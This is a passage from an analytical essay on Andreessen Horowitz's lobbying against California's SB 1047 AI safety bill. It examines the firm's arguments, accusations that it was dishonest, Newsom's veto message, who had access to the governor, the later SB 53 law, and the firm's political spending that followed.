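Wiener's answer was not in the July 3 text of the bill, which defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention doing business in California. Ramaswamy noticed this and argued that a developer could escape the bill by leaving the state, since courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Leaving would have been less certain to work for a developer that still offered its model to Californians, because a court might well have treated the release as conduct within the state.

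The letter's constitutional objection is in tension with this argument. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's power over trade between states, a state law may not burden interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. Ramaswamy called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil". Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and a court could have considered both points. But as predictions they conflict, because the further the bill reached beyond California, the more it burdened other states and the less a developer gained by moving. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

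The evidence about relocation was thin on both sides. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz cited HP's and Tesla's headquarters moves, Apple's new campus in North Carolina and a loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. All of these predated SB 1047. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its rules. That shows companies may avoid a regulated market, but it also supports Wiener's view that relocation alone does not help, because European rules affected both companies even though they are American. Wiener cited San Francisco's recovery and the technology industry's growth under California's privacy law, but neither tested the effect of a rule like SB 1047.

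Ramaswamy thought the risk of departures was greater because the bill regulated developers even if they never sold a model. The bill's pre-training duties did apply to these developers, but it was less clear what applied after training. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the ban on risky uses did not mention private or non-profit use, which left companies with in-house models unsure whether it covered them. The August amendments settled the question against developers by extending the ban to nearly all uses beyond training and evaluation.

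### The accusation of dishonesty

In the article *Lies and deception*, the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely accused a16z of building its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". They singled out the claim that developers had to prove their models safe and the claim, also made by Fei-Fei Li, that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. They also objected to the statements about startups and criminal liability.

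Lovely and Hashim were right about the June interview on the standard of proof, but they made a smaller mistake in writing that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. Until June 5 it had asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is stricter, though well short of certainty. On shutdown, they repeated Wiener's assurance without mentioning the looser wording of the July text or the separate duty over derivatives that gave open-source developers a better reason to object. They also faulted a16z for warning of "civil and in some cases criminal liability" without adding that liability applied only to people who lied to the government. That limit applied only to criminal liability.

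a16z had also complained that the bill's drafters worked without "serious collaboration" from developers, investors or researchers, and Midha described founders and investors as "blindsided". Hashim and Lovely replied that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks had contributed to it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate sponsored the bill, so his involvement says little about whether its critics had a hearing. Wiener's account is a better answer. He had published an outline in September 2023 and approached Y Combinator that year, although he acknowledged that a16z became involved later.

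Neither a16z nor its partner Martin Casado responded to the journalists' request for comment. Ramaswamy's letter, written before the article, is the closest thing to a reply. He rejected Wiener's description of the firm as fearmongers and said it had raised its concerns "in good faith". In the disputed statement, Wiener had quoted a16z as warning of liability for "model developers", the phrase used in the June interview. Ramaswamy changed this to "startups and their founders", which made the claim harder to defend.

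The letter's complaints about the shutdown clause and fine-tuning costs were plausibly made in good faith, since the July wording gave grounds for both. That is harder to believe of the June interview. Midha and his interviewer discussed the new $100 million test, so they knew of the June 5 amendments, which also stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. They may have overlooked that sentence, but a16z left the claim in an article that urged readers to lobby the Assembly.

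## What the record of the veto shows about the firm's influence

The only official explanation of the veto is Newsom's written message to the Senate, which agrees with a16z's case on some points and contradicts it on others. But governors write such messages to justify their decisions, and may leave out the reasons that mattered most. Judging the firm's influence therefore also requires asking who reached Newsom and what he would probably have done without them.

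### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which AI systems to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a system and would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks. He wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which seems to mean evidence about how its capabilities were developing.

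Newsom vetoed the bill but did not reject regulation. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

| Newsom's veto message | a16z's August 2 letter | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The bill could curtail innovation that serves the public | The bill would hinder innovation and investment | Close |
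| Rules should consider whether a system is used in high-risk settings | Regulation normally starts when companies deploy a product, and should penalize bad conduct | Close |
| Rules need empirical evidence | AI safety lacks standard metrics and benchmarks | Partial |
| Smaller models may be as dangerous as those the bill covers | The thresholds are arbitrary and will soon cover many startups | Opposed |
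| There is a problem to solve, and California has a role | Existing law already prohibits many of the harms, and the bill's benefits are "essentially nil" | Opposed |

Newsom's warning about smaller models is the hardest part of his veto message to reconcile with a16z's campaign. Taken literally, it supports covering more developers, including the startups that a16z said it was protecting. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that nobody in the debate seemed to hold this view. Opponents had feared that the bill would reach small models, and supporters had gladly promised that it would not. One of Alexander's sources offered a more charitable reading, that Newsom wanted the state to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. That reading fits the rest of the message and puts Newsom closer to a16z's position. Alexander thought that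 regulating applications would not address the dangers the bill targeted, since a terrorist group that fine-tuned a model would be unlikely to comply with California's rules.

Ramaswamy's letter raised seven main objections. Only the one about California's economy has a clear counterpart in Newsom's veto message, where he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention open-source models, kill switches, perjury or vague wording. The August amendments had already dealt with some of these complaints, so their absence from the message is weak evidence that a16z had failed to persuade him.

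### What he said before deciding

Newsom was more open about the pressure while the bill was on his desk. At a Salesforce conference in San Francisco on September 17, he spoke of a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). This was the closest he came in public to a16z's main theme. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and worried about the effect of "signing wrong bills over the course of a few years". TechCrunch noted that he also hinted that people had overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight.

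Governor Gavin Newsom told the Los Angeles Times in an interview that SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill, where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person is. He also recalled standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign.

If Newsom meant the remark about the last caller seriously, persuasion could still have changed the outcome in September, and access to him mattered a great deal. But he did not say who had called, and a governor who has privately made up his mind still has reasons to sound undecided. White and Korte (2024) called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year" in their Politico report, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*.

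### Access to the governor

Hiring Kinney gave a16z a plausible way to reach Newsom, but the claim that it used him to do so over SB 1047 is an inference. Neither the firm's lobbying report nor the press accounts of the veto describe Kinney or anyone from a16z discussing the bill with the governor. The firm sent its August letter to Wiener.

Such access was not unusual. White and Korte reported that the bill's opponents had hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. *California Blinks*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, described heavy lobbying of the governor's office by industry insiders on both sides, as well as by members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities.

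Wiener told KQED that he had met in person with a16z and other opponents, but that the governor's office had not engaged with him while the bill was in the legislature. Governors often negotiate changes to bills they want to sign, so this silence could mean that Newsom was reluctant early on. It could also have been habit, since Government Technology, a trade publication, noted in August that he generally did not comment on pending bills.

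### Allies with similar arguments

On July 17, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) named a16z as a reported investor in World Labs, the company of Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. On August 6, Li argued in a Fortune op-ed, *'The Godmother of AI'* (2024), that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development" and hurt universities and "little tech". She mentioned neither World Labs nor a16z.

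The investment became official on September 13, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Reuters reported in *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024) that a16z had jointly led the initial funding with two other venture firms. Casado and Wang (2024) announced the deal for a16z in *What's In a World?*, so Casado, the partner most prominent in the firm's fight against the bill, also had a hand in its investment in Li's company.

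None of this shows that a16z prompted the op-ed or shaped its contents. Li had her own reasons to care about open models, which her field uses for teaching and research, and her call for more public investment in academic AI was not a typical demand for a venture capitalist. She also had her own relationship with the governor. According to White and Korte, she had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier in the year, and when he vetoed the bill he named her among the academics who would lead a new group on AI guardrails. That is good evidence that he valued her judgement, but much weaker evidence of a16z's influence.

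In an August 15 letter, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives also asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* listed them as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán, Lou Correa and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. They wrote that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and deepfakes, and that methods for understanding AI safety were "still in their infancy".

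Newsom's message contains much of the same language as the letter from Congress. He praised bills on misinformation and deepfakes, called for protection against "demonstrable risks", and described AI as a technology "still in its infancy". Ramaswamy's letter for a16z did not make the argument about misinformation and deepfakes. These are common phrases, and Newsom's staff may have arrived at them independently, but if an opponent's letter did influence the message, it was more likely the one from Congress than a16z's.

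The firm might still have influenced the members of Congress. In a second letter, sent to the Speaker of the state Assembly on August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) named venture capital among the many interests their staff had consulted, alongside academics, civil society groups and federal agencies. Like a16z, they warned that the bill would weaken open-source development, entrench large companies and drive innovation elsewhere. Transformer wrote that a16z "appears to have the ear of Lofgren", but gave no evidence. However, Lofgren and Eshoo supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections and welcomed the new public reporting requirements, whereas Ramaswamy had praised nothing in the bill.

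Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined the opposition in mid-August. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted her as calling the bill "more harmful than helpful". Her statement cited Lofgren's position, and according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten, both she and the eight members of Congress had relied on Li's op-ed. Li's argument could thus have reached the governor through Congress, along with any influence a16z had on Li, but there is no evidence that a16z influenced her. Pelosi may also have had her own motive. Wiener was interested in her seat, and White and Korte reported that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken him before a contest with her daughter.

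### The public dispute

The firm's part in the wider debate is better documented than its access to officials. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, thanked the people he considered responsible for its defeat. He said Casado had "organized significant community efforts" and called Andreessen influential. But he also thanked Li, Garry Tan of Y Combinator, Meta's Yann LeCun and Clément Delangue, head of the open-source AI company Hugging Face.

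Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's technical effects. Hearing so many people in the industry call it dangerous, he said, might have persuaded them that a veto was the safer choice. If Kousser is right, a16z influenced Newsom by opposing the bill and recruiting other opponents, and would not have needed to speak with him privately.

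It is unclear how many of those voices depended on a16z. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thanked Wiener for his collaboration in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) but objected that the state board's power over the computing thresholds could harm open-source developers. Mozilla had defended open-source software for decades and needed no prompting. The campaign also seems to have had little success with the public. Alexander reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

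### Other explanations for the veto

Even without a16z's campaign, Newsom would have faced opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the National Venture Capital Association. Trade groups also appealed to him directly. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the harms that the bill addressed as "theoretical". On September 6 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto, citing the bill's "unrealistic guarantees", liability risks and kill switches. The trade groups' arguments were much like a16z's, so arguments of this kind cannot be traced to one opponent.

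Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, is perhaps the individual whose influence best rivals the firm's as an explanation for the veto. The Los Angeles Times listed him among technology donors who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Alexander put the gift at $200,000 and added that Conway had helped organize the industry against the recall. Transformer wrote that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and had reportedly lobbied hard to kill SB 1047. The donation is on record, but the accounts of his lobbying come from the bill's supporters. Even so, his tie to Newsom is better documented than any tie between Newsom and a16z's founders, whom the Times did not name in its partial list of donors.

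Newsom's own views may explain the veto better than any single opponent does. In 2023 he vetoed a union-backed bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and he announced his veto of a similar bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047. California's budget depends heavily on income tax from the technology industry's high earners. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition from that industry. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said a future presidential candidate would not want to anger technology donors. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry group Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto to Pluribus News, citing Newsom's concern for the state's economy.

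Industry opposition did not guarantee a veto, though. In the same session, Newsom signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and he signed 17 bills on AI. Most of the AI bills dealt with particular uses, and at the Salesforce conference he had called some of them "more surgical" than SB 1047. So he was probably leaning against SB 1047 for his own reasons, and a16z's campaign may have made the veto easier without changing the outcome.

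### How participants explained it

Roll Call reported that Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute". He did not claim credit for the veto in that post, and Conway, Tan and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman also praised the governor. Casado came closer to claiming credit in December. He said that a venture capitalist should be one voice among others, but that in this case "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He was describing the public debate, and did not say that he had persuaded Newsom.

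Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill's failure showed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed an industry pressure campaign. All three explanations are about the industry as a whole.

Alexander thought a16z's campaign was dishonest and said it had attracted most of the attention on Twitter, but he judged that the firm was "only one of several major players" and perhaps not the one with the most political clout. He suspected that Conway mattered more. His account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side, who could not observe the governor's deliberations. It still deserves some weight, because people who disliked a16z this much had a strong motive to exaggerate its role.

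### The comparison with SB 53

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not forbid the release of risky models or require a shutdown capability or yearly outside audits. Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to write into law promises that companies had already made.

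SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore leaves out the smaller models that Newsom had warned about a year earlier, and it gives no more weight than SB 1047 did to whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. Either Newsom had changed his mind on these points, or they had mattered less to him in 2024 than the burden on developers, which was also the main complaint of a16z and the other opponents.

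Too much changed between the 2024 veto and Newsom's signing of SB 53 to conclude that pressure decided the veto. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, with Li among its leaders, had given him the evidence he said he wanted. Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025) reported that the group warned of "irreversible harms" from AI without proper safeguards. Republicans in Washington were proposing a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and Newsom was accusing President Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety", so signing a state law had a political appeal it had lacked before. How much a16z spent on SB 53, and how hard it pressed Newsom over the bill, is unconfirmed. Even if the firm fought SB 53 as hard as it had fought SB 1047, the milder bill was easier to sign.

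### The firm's political spending after 2024

a16z went on to fund groups that opposed state regulation of AI. One of them, the American Innovators Network, campaigned in California on behalf of "Little Tech", the term Li had used in her op-ed. Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from an advocacy group critical of the industry, put the network's Sacramento lobbying at $40,000 for the first half of 2025. Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported about $200,000. The network also spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads aimed at Californians in three months.

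The firm was also active in other states. Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (August 2025) reported that a16z and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" to persuade New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto an AI safety bill. Hochul later signed an amended version. In the first quarter of 2026, the American Innovators Network paid a lobbying firm $10,000 to press for a federal law overriding state AI rules, according to the watchdog group Revolving Door Project.

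The election spending that followed came too late to affect the veto, but it involved far larger sums than the lobbying in 2024. a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support friendly candidates of both parties in state and national races. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz had given the super PAC $25 million and that it had over $51 million on hand, based on filings released on April 15, 2026. The founders' $25 million was about 130 times what Amazon paid its four Sacramento lobbying firms in the quarter when Newsom made his decision.
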